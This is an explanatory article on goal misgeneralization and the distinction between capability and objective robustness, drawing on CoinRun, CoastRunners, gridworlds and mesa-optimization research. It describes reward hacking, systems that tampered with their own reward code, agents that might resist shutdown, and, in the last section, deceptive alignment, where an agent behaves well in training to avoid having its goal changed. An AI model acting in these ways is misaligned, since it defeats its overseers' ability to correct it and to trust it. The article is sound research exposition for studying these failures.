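# Capability robustness and objective robustness in AI alignment

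## Two ways a trained system can fail in a new situation

In situations unlike those it was trained on, a machine-learning system with capability robustness stays competent, and one with objective robustness keeps pursuing the goal that its training rewarded. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, distinguish the two because a system can competently pursue a different goal. Since 2022 they have mostly called this failure goal misgeneralization.

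The usual example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped across the level as skilfully as before, but it often went straight past the coin to the far end, apparently because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

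An agent can also fail at CoinRun by dying on an obstacle or getting stuck, so that it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this failure in their conference talk slides by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

### Learning from reward

Both failures come from how a reinforcement learning agent learns, which is by trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives a state, a description of its situation (in CoinRun, the picture on the screen), and takes an action, such as a step or a jump. The agent then receives a new state and a reward. In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, reaching the coin earns 10 and everything else earns 0.

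The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. The network starts out acting more or less at random and plays many rounds. After each batch of rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly, making actions that led to more reward than expected more likely and those that led to less reward than expected less likely.

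Nobody writes "collect the coin" into the network. The reward affects the policy only through these nudges, which stop when training ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that the system's output then depends on the network training has produced, and no longer on the training objective. On levels where the coin lies at the right-hand end, a network that heads for the coin earns the same reward as an equally skillful network that heads for the right-hand end.

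Training also covers only some of the situations an agent might meet. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun to measure how much this matters. A program generates each level from a starting number, so the supply is practically endless. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did substantially worse on the new levels than on the training levels, and some gap remained even at 16,000. The agents that did best trained on a new level every round. If an agent has in effect memorized its training levels, its failure on a new one is a failure of capability.

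But those new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, and the coin was at the far right in all of them. A distribution is the range of situations a system meets, together with how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a change in the distribution between training and later use, and the later situations are then called "out of distribution". Moving the coin is one such shift, and so is changing the contrast of the picture. More levels of the old kind help prevent memorization, but they don't separate the coin from its location, because it is always at the far right.

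*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines two ways a policy that behaves well in training can fail out of distribution. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, its behavior competently advances the wrong high-level goal.

### Three objectives and four outcomes

"Go right" is a proxy for "get the coin", meaning that the two goals agree in training but can diverge elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues give an even simpler example, a thought experiment in which an agent learns to navigate mazes where all the doors are red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors or, just as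 reliably, to the red objects, and we can't predict which from its training scores.

Cases like this are hard to discuss while the word "goal" has to cover three different things:

- The **intended objective** is what the designers want the system to achieve.
- The **base objective** is the reward that training actually optimizes (or, outside reinforcement learning, the loss function, a measure of error that training drives down).
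- The **behavioral objective** is the goal that the system appears to pursue, judging from what it does.

In CoinRun, the intended objective and the base objective are both to reach the coin. The behavioral objective seemed to be the same until researchers moved the coin and the agent kept going right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) sort objectives in much the same way in *Goal Misgeneralization*, calling them the ideal, design and revealed objectives.

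A behavioral objective describes how an agent behaves. It does not imply that the agent wants anything, and the definition that Shah and colleagues use does not require the network to represent a goal. Several descriptions may fit the same behavior. "Head for the tall wall at the end" would explain most of what the CoinRun agent did about as well as "go right", and Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to choose between them. Some descriptions are uninformative. Hubinger and colleagues observe that one can describe a bottle cap as having the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it always achieves. The concept is useful only when a fairly simple goal predicts what a system will do across many situations.

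With these terms the two kinds of robustness have short definitions. Capability robustness means that a system remains competent, relative to its own behavioral objective, under distribution shift. Objective robustness means that its behavioral objective stays in line with the base objective under distribution shift. Either can hold or fail, which makes four cases. Here is what someone watching CoinRun would see in each of them after the coin has moved:

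| | Objective holds | Objective fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability holds** | The agent makes for the coin wherever it lies and collects it. High score. | The agent clears the obstacles, passes the coin and finishes at the right-hand end. Low score. |
| **Capability fails** | The agent turns toward the coin but dies or gets stuck on the way. Low score. | The agent heads right, ignores the coin, and dies or gets stuck before the end. Low score. |

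The two lower boxes are often hard to tell apart in practice, because an agent that falls into the first pit has shown very little about where it was going. Langosco and colleagues simply counted every agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure. The boundaries between the boxes are also not sharp, since an agent may be partly competent, or may collect the coin when it is close by and otherwise keep running.

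Three of the four boxes have a low score, so a total score cannot distinguish the two failures. Suppose an agent collects the coin in 40 levels out of 100, at 10 points a coin. Its average score is 4 whether it died in the other 60 levels or ran flawlessly to the wrong place. For this reason, Mikulik (2019) objects to treating robustness as a single quantity in *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the work with Hubinger. He grants that the single quantity has the advantage that people know how to measure it, by comparing performance on the base objective in training with performance elsewhere. He had no obvious way to measure capability and alignment as separate axes.

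In some environments, the number of points an agent loses gives a clue to how it failed. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully and kept losing points, although standing still would usually have left its score near zero. They still needed the agent's path to see what had gone wrong, because an agent blundering into penalties could also end up with a very negative total.

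Agents can act on consistent preferences, rather than flounder, in situations where training never settled what they should prefer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular color and shape. Most of the agents then had a second round of training, usually with a different object. The researchers afterwards offered the agents pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. The agents chose consistently enough that giving each object a single score, separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs that the researchers had held back. This was an easy test of capability, since the mazes stayed the same in kind and only the objects changed.

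### How specification gaming differs

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with an older and better-known problem, in which the reward is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that these points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

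This is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a flawed reward or instruction in a way the designers did not want. The boat scored very well on its flawed reward. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, because the designers wanted it to get the coin and rewarded only that, but the agent scored badly on it after the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction by asking how the unwanted behavior scores on the training reward.

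The boat's behavior fits the base objective, but the base objective differs from what the designers intended. In CoinRun, the base objective matches the designers' intent, and the agent's behavior departs from both. The boat also went wrong without needing a new situation, because circling already earned the most reward in training. Fixing the boat's behavior requires changing the CoastRunners reward, whereas the CoinRun reward can stay the same and the training levels have to change.

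The terms for this distinction are inconsistent. Many authors call the boat's behavior reward hacking. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "goal misspecification" with "goal misgeneralisation" and uses the misplaced coin to illustrate the latter.

How much of a failure to blame on the specification also depends partly on how the word is defined. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counts the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task. On that reading, putting every coin at the right-hand end was a bad specification, and the CoinRun failure starts to look like a specification problem too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) goes some way toward this view. It traces specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified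 one, meaning that several goals fit the training data equally well but differ on new data. Under either definition, the boat did well on its reward and the CoinRun agent did badly.

The two problems can also occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment in which AI systems were trained in environments that left room for minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Those systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The flaw in the original reward explains the flattery, but explaining the tampering also requires an account of how a habit learned in one setting carried over into another.

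## 2016–2018: robustness as one part of AI safety

Machine-learning researchers in the mid-2010s called a system robust if it kept giving correct outputs when its inputs changed. They were often thinking of systems that labeled pictures or transcribed speech, and few people would have asked what goal such a system was pursuing when it made a mistake.

Inputs can change simply because the world differs from the training data. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe speech recognizers trained on clean recordings that do very badly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their wrong answers. They wanted a model under distribution shift to perform well most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

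One standard remedy assumes that the right output for each input stays the same and only the frequency of the inputs changes. It weights each training example by how common such inputs will be in later use divided by how common they were in training. If noisy recordings make up a tenth of the training data and half of later use, each one gets a weight of five. Amodei and colleagues warn that the method becomes unreliable unless the training and later distributions are similar. It could not have helped in CoinRun, because the training data contained no examples of misplaced coins to weight more heavily.

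Someone can also alter an input slightly on purpose to cause an error, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for small changes to an image that would maximize a network's prediction error. A person could hardly see the changes, but the network misclassified the image, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the errors to the largely linear way these networks combine their inputs. Thousands of tiny changes that push the output in the same direction can add up to a large change. Training on adversarial examples lowered one network's error rate on handwritten digits, but the problem remained, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial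 Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt to understand it.

In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network that recognizes a picture of a sloth with more than 99 percent confidence. After each pixel is changed by less than 1 percent of its range, the network classifies the picture as a race car with the same confidence. They define robustness as acceptably high performance even in the worst case, and they looked for worst cases in agents too. Agents that matched people's average performance at navigating mazes completely failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple ones. Measuring only whether an agent finds the goal doesn't distinguish an agent that is lost from one that is competently heading somewhere else.

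### Accidents with the right objective

Amodei and colleagues were writing about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior from badly designed AI systems. They sorted accidents by where in the design process something had gone wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The designers may choose the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes. Better learning would not help, because the behavior really does earn the most reward.
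- The designers may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and put aside stray cellphones, but it can't ask the office staff about every object.
- The designers may write down the right objective and get a system that has learned badly, from too little data, poorly chosen data or too simple a model. Distributional shift belongs here.

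The CoinRun agent fits the last description, since its reward was correct and its training levels were poorly chosen. But Amodei and colleagues also say that systems in this group would behave correctly if they had perfect beliefs. That is true of one of their own examples, an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly perceives that some region is short of electricity. It fits CoinRun less well, because an agent that heads for the right-hand end could have a perfect map of the level, with the coin marked on it, and still run past the coin. To make it fit, one would have to count "reaching the end is what earns the reward" among the agent's beliefs.

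Another example from Amodei and colleagues could be a failure of either capability robustness or objective robustness. The robot encounters office pets for the first time and tries to wash them with soap. It may mistake a cat for a dirty cushion, or it may recognize an animal and clean it anyway. They didn't need to distinguish between these explanations, because they wanted a robot that notices when a situation is unfamiliar, whichever mistake it would otherwise make.

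"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses adversarial examples as part of the problem of wrong objectives. If a neural network computes an agent's reward, the agent may find situations that fool the network into giving a high reward.

### A visible reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave a simple rule for this kind of sorting. Its environments are grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. An environment poses a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical.

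Leike and colleagues' boat race is a grid version of CoastRunners and poses a specification problem. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The hidden performance function measures net clockwise progress around the track over 100 steps. The agent can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile as by sailing laps. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward by stepping back and forth instead of completing the race.

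Lava world poses a robustness problem. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge to reach a goal cell worth 50 points, and it loses a point with every step. The map is always the same in training, but in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The reward measures exactly what the designers want, yet the agents did badly in the test, where Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Leike and colleagues call the agents' behavior erratic. For example, some ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

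Bumping into a wall looks like simple incompetence. Running at the lava is harder to interpret, since the agent may have been skillfully following the route where the bridge used to be. Both count as robustness failures under the rule, because it depends only on two functions that the designers wrote, not on what the agent does.

The robustness group also included a problem that did not involve distribution shift. In this environment, an agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which it moves at random most of the time. The standard Rainbow agent drank the whisky on the same map it had trained on.

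Leike and colleagues suggested prioritizing specification problems. Any agent has an incentive to overcome its robustness problems, because becoming more robust will probably earn it more reward, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This argument applies only to an agent that still pursues the reward. The trained CoinRun agent achieves its own goal of going right just as well when it misses the coin, so it has no incentive to change. Further training with the coin in other places could correct it, but someone would first have to notice that the training lacked such levels.

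### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018 DeepMind started a safety research blog. Its first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, according to Vika's (2018) LessWrong post *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories. It describes robustness as keeping a system within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, assurance as letting human operators analyze and understand the system, and specification as making the system's behavior match the designer's intentions.

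Taken literally, that definition of specification covers the CoinRun failure, because nobody intended the agent to run past the coin. The definition of robustness also covers it, if missing the coin counts as unsafe. The categories overlap because specification concerns what the designers wanted, while robustness concerns the setting in which the system fails.

The scheme also distinguishes three levels of specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains them with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting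 the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behavior once it is in use.

The gridworld rule compares only the ideal specification with the design specification. Adding the revealed specification gives the CoinRun agent's behavior its own category. Shah and colleagues, who took their three objectives from this scheme, treat specification gaming as a mismatch between ideal and design, and goal misgeneralization as a mismatch between design and revealed. Their one change is that they don't assume a single revealed objective, because what an agent appears to pursue can depend on its surroundings.

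Here is how the boat and the two CoinRun failures come out under each way of sorting:

| Failure | Source of the accident (2016) | Reward and performance functions (2017) | Gap between specifications (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat circles for points | Wrong objective | They differ: specification | Ideal and design |
| The CoinRun agent runs past the moved coin | Right objective, bad learning | They agree: robustness | Design and revealed |
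| The CoinRun agent gets stuck after a change of contrast | Right objective, bad learning | They agree: robustness | Design and revealed |

The two CoinRun rows are identical. A robot that drops the mug out of clumsiness also departs from its design specification, so the gap between the design and revealed specifications includes both incompetence and competent pursuit of a different goal. Shah and colleagues had to add the condition that the behavior remain coherent to pick out goal misgeneralization. Two pieces from 2018 came close to giving capability and alignment separate axes, as Mikulik did in 2019.

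### The reward-result gap

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using people's feedback to train a model that predicts what they want, and then using that model to reward an agent. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It also allows two kinds of failure, because the reward model may be wrong, and an agent trained on a good reward model may still not do what the model rewards.

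They call this second discrepancy the reward-result gap and define it using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from behavior a reward function that would explain it. The gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that a perfect version of the method would recover from the agent's policy. It is the difference between what the agent is rewarded for and what it seems to be optimizing, which is almost the same as the later distinction between base objective and behavioral objective.

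But Leike and colleagues treated the gap mainly as a failure to learn well enough. The causes they list include too infrequent rewards, stalled training, too little exploration, and shifted or adversarial inputs. Any of these might leave an agent incompetent, and some might leave it competent at the wrong thing, but Leike and colleagues did not separate the two outcomes.

Their definition would not separate the two either. Like the bottle cap, an agent that spends an entire episode bumping into a wall perfectly achieves some objective, in this case a reward for touching walls. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss inverse reinforcement learning, noting that behavior alone does not identify a reward function. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes no action better than another. They note that one can identify a person's reward function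 by assuming that the person is fully rational and choosing a suitable series of tasks. Moving the coin around is a crude way of choosing tasks for an agent. But it is harder to assume that an agent that has just failed is fully rational, since we are trying to establish whether it is competent.

### Benign and malign failures

Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2016 paper with Amodei and colleagues, made the distinction more directly in February 2018. He was looking for ways to ensure that a powerful system never fails catastrophically, even in new or very rare situations. In what he called a benign failure, the system meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and performs poorly. It may act erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal. By these definitions, the CoinRun agent that gets stuck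 fails benignly and the one that runs past the coin fails malignly, though neither does any harm.

Christiano hoped that this would make the problem smaller. He thought that eliminating every benign failure was neither possible nor necessary, although he accepted that incompetence could be disastrous when the stakes are high. He thought malign failures were less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. He reasoned that a network becomes intelligent only in the parts that training exercises. A malign failure has to use those parts, so researchers might find it by studying how the network works on its training data, without imagining every situation it could meet later. The CoinRun agent learned to run and jump on levels that its trainers could inspect, but whether they could have found its preference for the right-hand end in the same way depends on how well anyone can read a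 network's workings. Christiano hoped this approach would work but did not claim to have shown that it would.

He also described a case that blurs the distinction. Suppose a system predicts what a person would prefer and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search will favor strategies that exploit the error. The system then works competently against the person because of an ordinary mistake about their preferences.

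## 2019–2020: robustness divided into capability and objective

In Christiano's example, the designers built the search for strategies into the system. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered what might happen if training produced a network that searches this way without anyone planning it.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that earn more reward. An image classifier generally isn't one, even though training has optimized it. But a network could learn to predict the results of several plans and choose the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (they give *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*), and the goal it uses to rank plans its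 mesa-objective.

A mesa-objective is part of how a network works, so an agent that doesn't search has none, although it still has a behavioral objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, and it produced brains that make plans to get food, company and comfort. Someone who decides not to have children may be planning very competently while doing badly by the standard of spreading genes. They offer this only as an evocative analogy that would not hold up under close scrutiny.

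### How training might produce an optimizer

Whether search is worth learning depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The best chess and Go programs of the time relied on hand-written search procedures. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well without such a procedure would plausibly have to learn something similar.

They made the point with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidates. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits in total. Training uses f(x) of them to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

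(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimization, and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest. The first term shrinks as N grows, because training has to spread its effort. The second doesn't, because the network can apply all of its search to whatever situation it is in.

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability requires 10 bits of training. In an environment with 5 situations, a network that can't search gets 200 bits for each, while a network with the maximum 100 bits of search gets only 100. With 100 situations, the network that can't search gets 10 bits for each, while the searching one still gets 100. So varied environments favor search, at least in this model, which Hubinger and colleagues say rests on many questionable simplifications.

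A bias toward simple solutions also favors search. A network could get through one long maze by storing every turn, but a general method for finding paths may take less space to describe. Penalizing computing time, however, favors stored rules, and training by small improvements may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one is useless. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical arguments for these claims but no examples, and they called their work speculative.

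### Goals that agree only in training

Training rates a network only by its actions, so it cannot directly favor the right mesa-objective over a wrong one that produces the same actions. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its goal agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They call it robustly aligned if the two agree across distributions. An agent that plans routes to red objects in the maze with red doors would be pseudo-aligned.

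Richer training data may not determine which goal the network learns, even if the data shows which goal is rewarded. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the light. The delay before the reward shows that it comes from the light and not from the button press. But an agent whose goal is to press the button and an agent whose goal is to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

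The wrong goal may also take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain learns to avoid stubbing its toes with far less thought.

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways in which a cleaning robot could be pseudo-aligned:

- Its goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. This leaves the floors clean until the robot has a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again.
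- Its goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors because that is the easiest place to find dust, and stops when it discovers the soil in a potted plant.
- Its goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns better.

The last robot behaves well because of a defect in its understanding. Correcting the defect makes it more capable but also makes it stop cleaning, so improving capability can expose a wrong goal. A mesa-optimizer's goal may also differ slightly from the base objective because the network can't represent that objective exactly.

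Hubinger and colleagues described the risk that a pseudo-aligned system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They said little more about that contrast, but one of them, Vladimir Mikulik, discussed it separately two months later.

### Mikulik's two axes

Mikulik posted *2-D Robustness* on August 30, 2019. He had developed the idea with three of his coauthors, Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Hubinger, but they had found no natural place for it in their paper. He notes that training selects a mesa-optimizer for its performance on the base objective, so we can expect it to do well on the training distribution. Out of distribution, it may break or competently achieve some other objective. Mikulik matches these outcomes to Christiano's benign and malign failures, respectively.

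Mikulik extended Christiano's division of failures into two kinds by plotting the robustness of capabilities and the robustness of alignment on separate axes. On a single scale, more robustness is always better, but with two axes, more robust capabilities are good only insofar as alignment is robust too. Suppose the CoinRun agent is trained to stop getting stuck when the contrast changes, but it keeps its habit of heading right. Its capabilities are then more robust, but it now also runs past coins in lighting where it would previously have got stuck. Mikulik suggests that in some cases we might prefer a system that is totally confused in a new situation to one that competently pursues the wrong objective, since the competent system might resist being shut down.

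With no obvious way to measure either axis, he recommended the picture as an intuition. A reader called William_S suggested a way to measure capability in the comments on *2-D Robustness*:

1. Use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the system's behavior in the new situation.
2. Train a fresh system on that reward function until it does as well as the original.
3. Count the training steps this takes. More steps mean that the original was more capable.

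This would work fairly well for an agent that keeps bumping into a wall. Its inferred reward might be for touching walls, but an untrained agent would learn to do that very quickly, so the original would get a low score for capability. An untrained agent would take much longer to match one that clears every obstacle in CoinRun. The inference in the first step is the weak point, because many reward functions fit the same behavior.

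Mikulik's alignment axis compares the base objective with a mesa-objective, so it applies only to systems that search. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, strongly agreed with the distinction in September 2019 but wanted to drop that restriction. He preferred to consider any model whose capabilities are robust but whose goal is not. He thought the question of whether a model performs search internally was much harder.

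### Two experiments waiting to be run

Nobody had yet trained an agent specifically to show the second failure. In September 2019 Hubinger proposed an experiment to do so. An agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end, and would then enter a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If it got lost, its capabilities would have failed to generalize. If it went to the end, it would have generalized as intended. If it found its way skilfully to the arrow, its capabilities would have generalized without its objective. One reader was unsure from the description whether the agent was supposed to reach the exit or the arrow. The agent couldn't tell from the small mazes either, because the arrow is always at the exit.

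Hubinger worried about showing something trivial. If researchers build an environment where two rewards are always identical, they should not be very surprised when an agent learns the wrong one. He wanted a more natural environment, perhaps a physics simulation or Minecraft, with many possible proxies but few enough that researchers could identify the one the agent had learned. He also thought the network would have to search internally, since otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalize.

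Shah disagreed about the search, arguing that simpler learned rules can also work well in new situations. He also expected that a larger maze would more likely than not make the agent fail completely. This is a practical difficulty for any such test, because the new situation must be different enough to separate the two goals but familiar enough for the agent to still act.

A few days after Hubinger's proposal, Matthew Barnett described a simpler environment, a grid with walls, keys and chests. An agent picks up a key by moving onto it and uses up one key to open each chest. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for the keys. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that only tries to collect keys will keep running into chests and do well. Barnett proposed then testing the agent in a much larger maze with the proportions reversed, where an agent with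 the proxy goal of collecting keys would spend its time gathering keys it had no use for.

To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Barnett proposed writing two more agents by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, and checking which of them the trained agent resembled. If the trained agent moved easily through the large maze and collected many keys but opened few chests, he would count that as a malign failure.

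A commenter pointed out that the result might depend on how much the agent can see. If it saw the whole map, it could learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would still work after the proportions changed. If it saw only the five-by-five area around it, it would have to explore, and would probably learn to pick up every key it found. The first results from environments like these came in 2021.

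### Hubinger's definitions of November 2020

By then researchers were using "inner alignment" in two senses. In the 2019 paper it meant closing the gap between a mesa-optimizer's goal and the base objective, while outer alignment meant closing the gap between the base objective and what people want. Hubinger had used a wider sense when he introduced his maze, saying that inner alignment fails whenever capabilities generalize but the objective does not, which can happen without a mesa-optimizer. In November 2020 he kept the narrow meaning for inner alignment and called the wider condition objective robustness.

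He gave these definitions as part of a tree, which Abram Demski restates in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) as a set of nested subgoals:

| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no action that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. |
| Intent alignment | Perfect pursuit of the agent's behavioral objective would be impact aligned. |
| Outer alignment | Any model that performed optimally on the base objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned. |
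| Objective robustness | Perfect pursuit of the agent's behavioral objective would include nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioral objective even out of distribution. |
| Inner alignment | The agent is a mesa-optimizer, and perfect pursuit of its mesa-objective would include nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. |

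"Perfect pursuit" refers to what Hubinger calls the optimal policy, which is how an agent would behave if it never made mistakes. He uses it to judge whether a goal is acceptable separately from how well the agent achieves it. Impact alignment is the only entry in the table that solely concerns what the agent actually does, including its mistakes.

Three implications connect the definitions.

Inner alignment gives objective robustness. A mesa-optimizer chooses its actions by how well they serve its mesa-objective, so the goal it appears to pursue should be its mesa-objective. If the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the apparent goal should be too.

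Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment. If the base objective captures what people care about and the behavioral objective stays aligned with it, the behavioral objective is acceptable to people.

Intent alignment and capability robustness together give impact alignment. An agent with an acceptable goal can still do harm by making mistakes. Capability robustness rules this out by ensuring the agent pursues its goal effectively in new situations too.

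### One robot, four failures

A cleaning robot might learn its job in one office and then move to another. Its training rewarded clean floors with nothing damaged, and it chooses actions by comparing plans. If its internal goal matches that reward and its skills carry over to the new office, every condition in the tree holds and the office gets clean.

Now suppose the new office has glass doors, which the robot can't detect, and it drives through one. Only capability robustness has failed. The robot is intent aligned, because its goal was acceptable and it would have left the door intact if it had pursued that goal perfectly, but it is not impact aligned, because it hit the door.

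Now suppose the robot has working sensors but its internal goal is to fill its dust bag, as in one of the examples from 2019. The old office had no plants, so nobody noticed the wrong goal. In the new office, the robot vacuums the soil out of every pot. The reward was right and the robot is fully competent, but inner alignment has failed, along with objective robustness and intent alignment.

For an example of outer misalignment, suppose instead that the designers had rewarded the robot for the weight of dust it collected, and that its internal goal matches this reward exactly. The robot again empties the pots. To an observer it would look the same as the previous robot, but its designers rewarded something different. As with the CoastRunners boat, the designers would have to change the reward, because further training in offices with plants would only reward this robot for emptying pots.

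In the final case, the reward is correct again, but the robot no longer plans. It follows fixed rules, one of which is to drive toward anything brown and crumbly and switch on the suction, so it also empties the pots. Inner alignment doesn't apply to this robot because it has no mesa-objective, but its objective robustness has failed.

### Why inner alignment is the narrower condition

The implications in the tree hold in only one direction. For example, inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness, but a system that follows rules could have objective robustness without inner alignment if its rules happened to serve the base objective everywhere.

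Barnett had made the corresponding point about failures in January 2020. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a simulated lunar lander that is rewarded for landing on a pad between two flags. In training, the pad is always red. The lander might learn a short list of rules, such as firing its left thruster at 45 percent and its right at 50 percent when the red ground is to the left, and never compare plans. If someone later paints the pad blue and a crater red, it will steer competently into the crater. Barnett argues that more complicated agents of this kind, with a very large stock of routines, could become highly competent.

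Hubinger agreed in reply that simple examples like the lander were possible. He still thought, though with considerable uncertainty, that a system would need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Demski thinks Hubinger singles out inner alignment in the tree for a similar reason, because Hubinger expects the worst behavior to come from systems with misaligned goals of their own. Demski would have defined intent alignment by the mesa-objective, which removes objective robustness from the tree. In 2022, Shah and colleagues instead defined goal misgeneralization in a way that doesn't require a system to have an internal goal.

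### Where deceptive alignment belongs

In the failures described so far, the agent behaves well in training because its goal happens to coincide with the reward there. Hubinger and colleagues also considered a mesa-optimizer that behaves well because it understands it is in training, which they call deceptive alignment. They illustrate it with a small grid where the base objective is to reach corner A, while the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds, the first two of which are training. If the agent goes to B in either training round, training permanently changes its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three rounds. An agent that knows this can therefore reach B more often by going to A during training.

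Hubinger and colleagues list three requirements for this behavior. The agent's goal must extend beyond the next change to its network, the agent must understand that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They were unsure when training would produce goals that extend that far.

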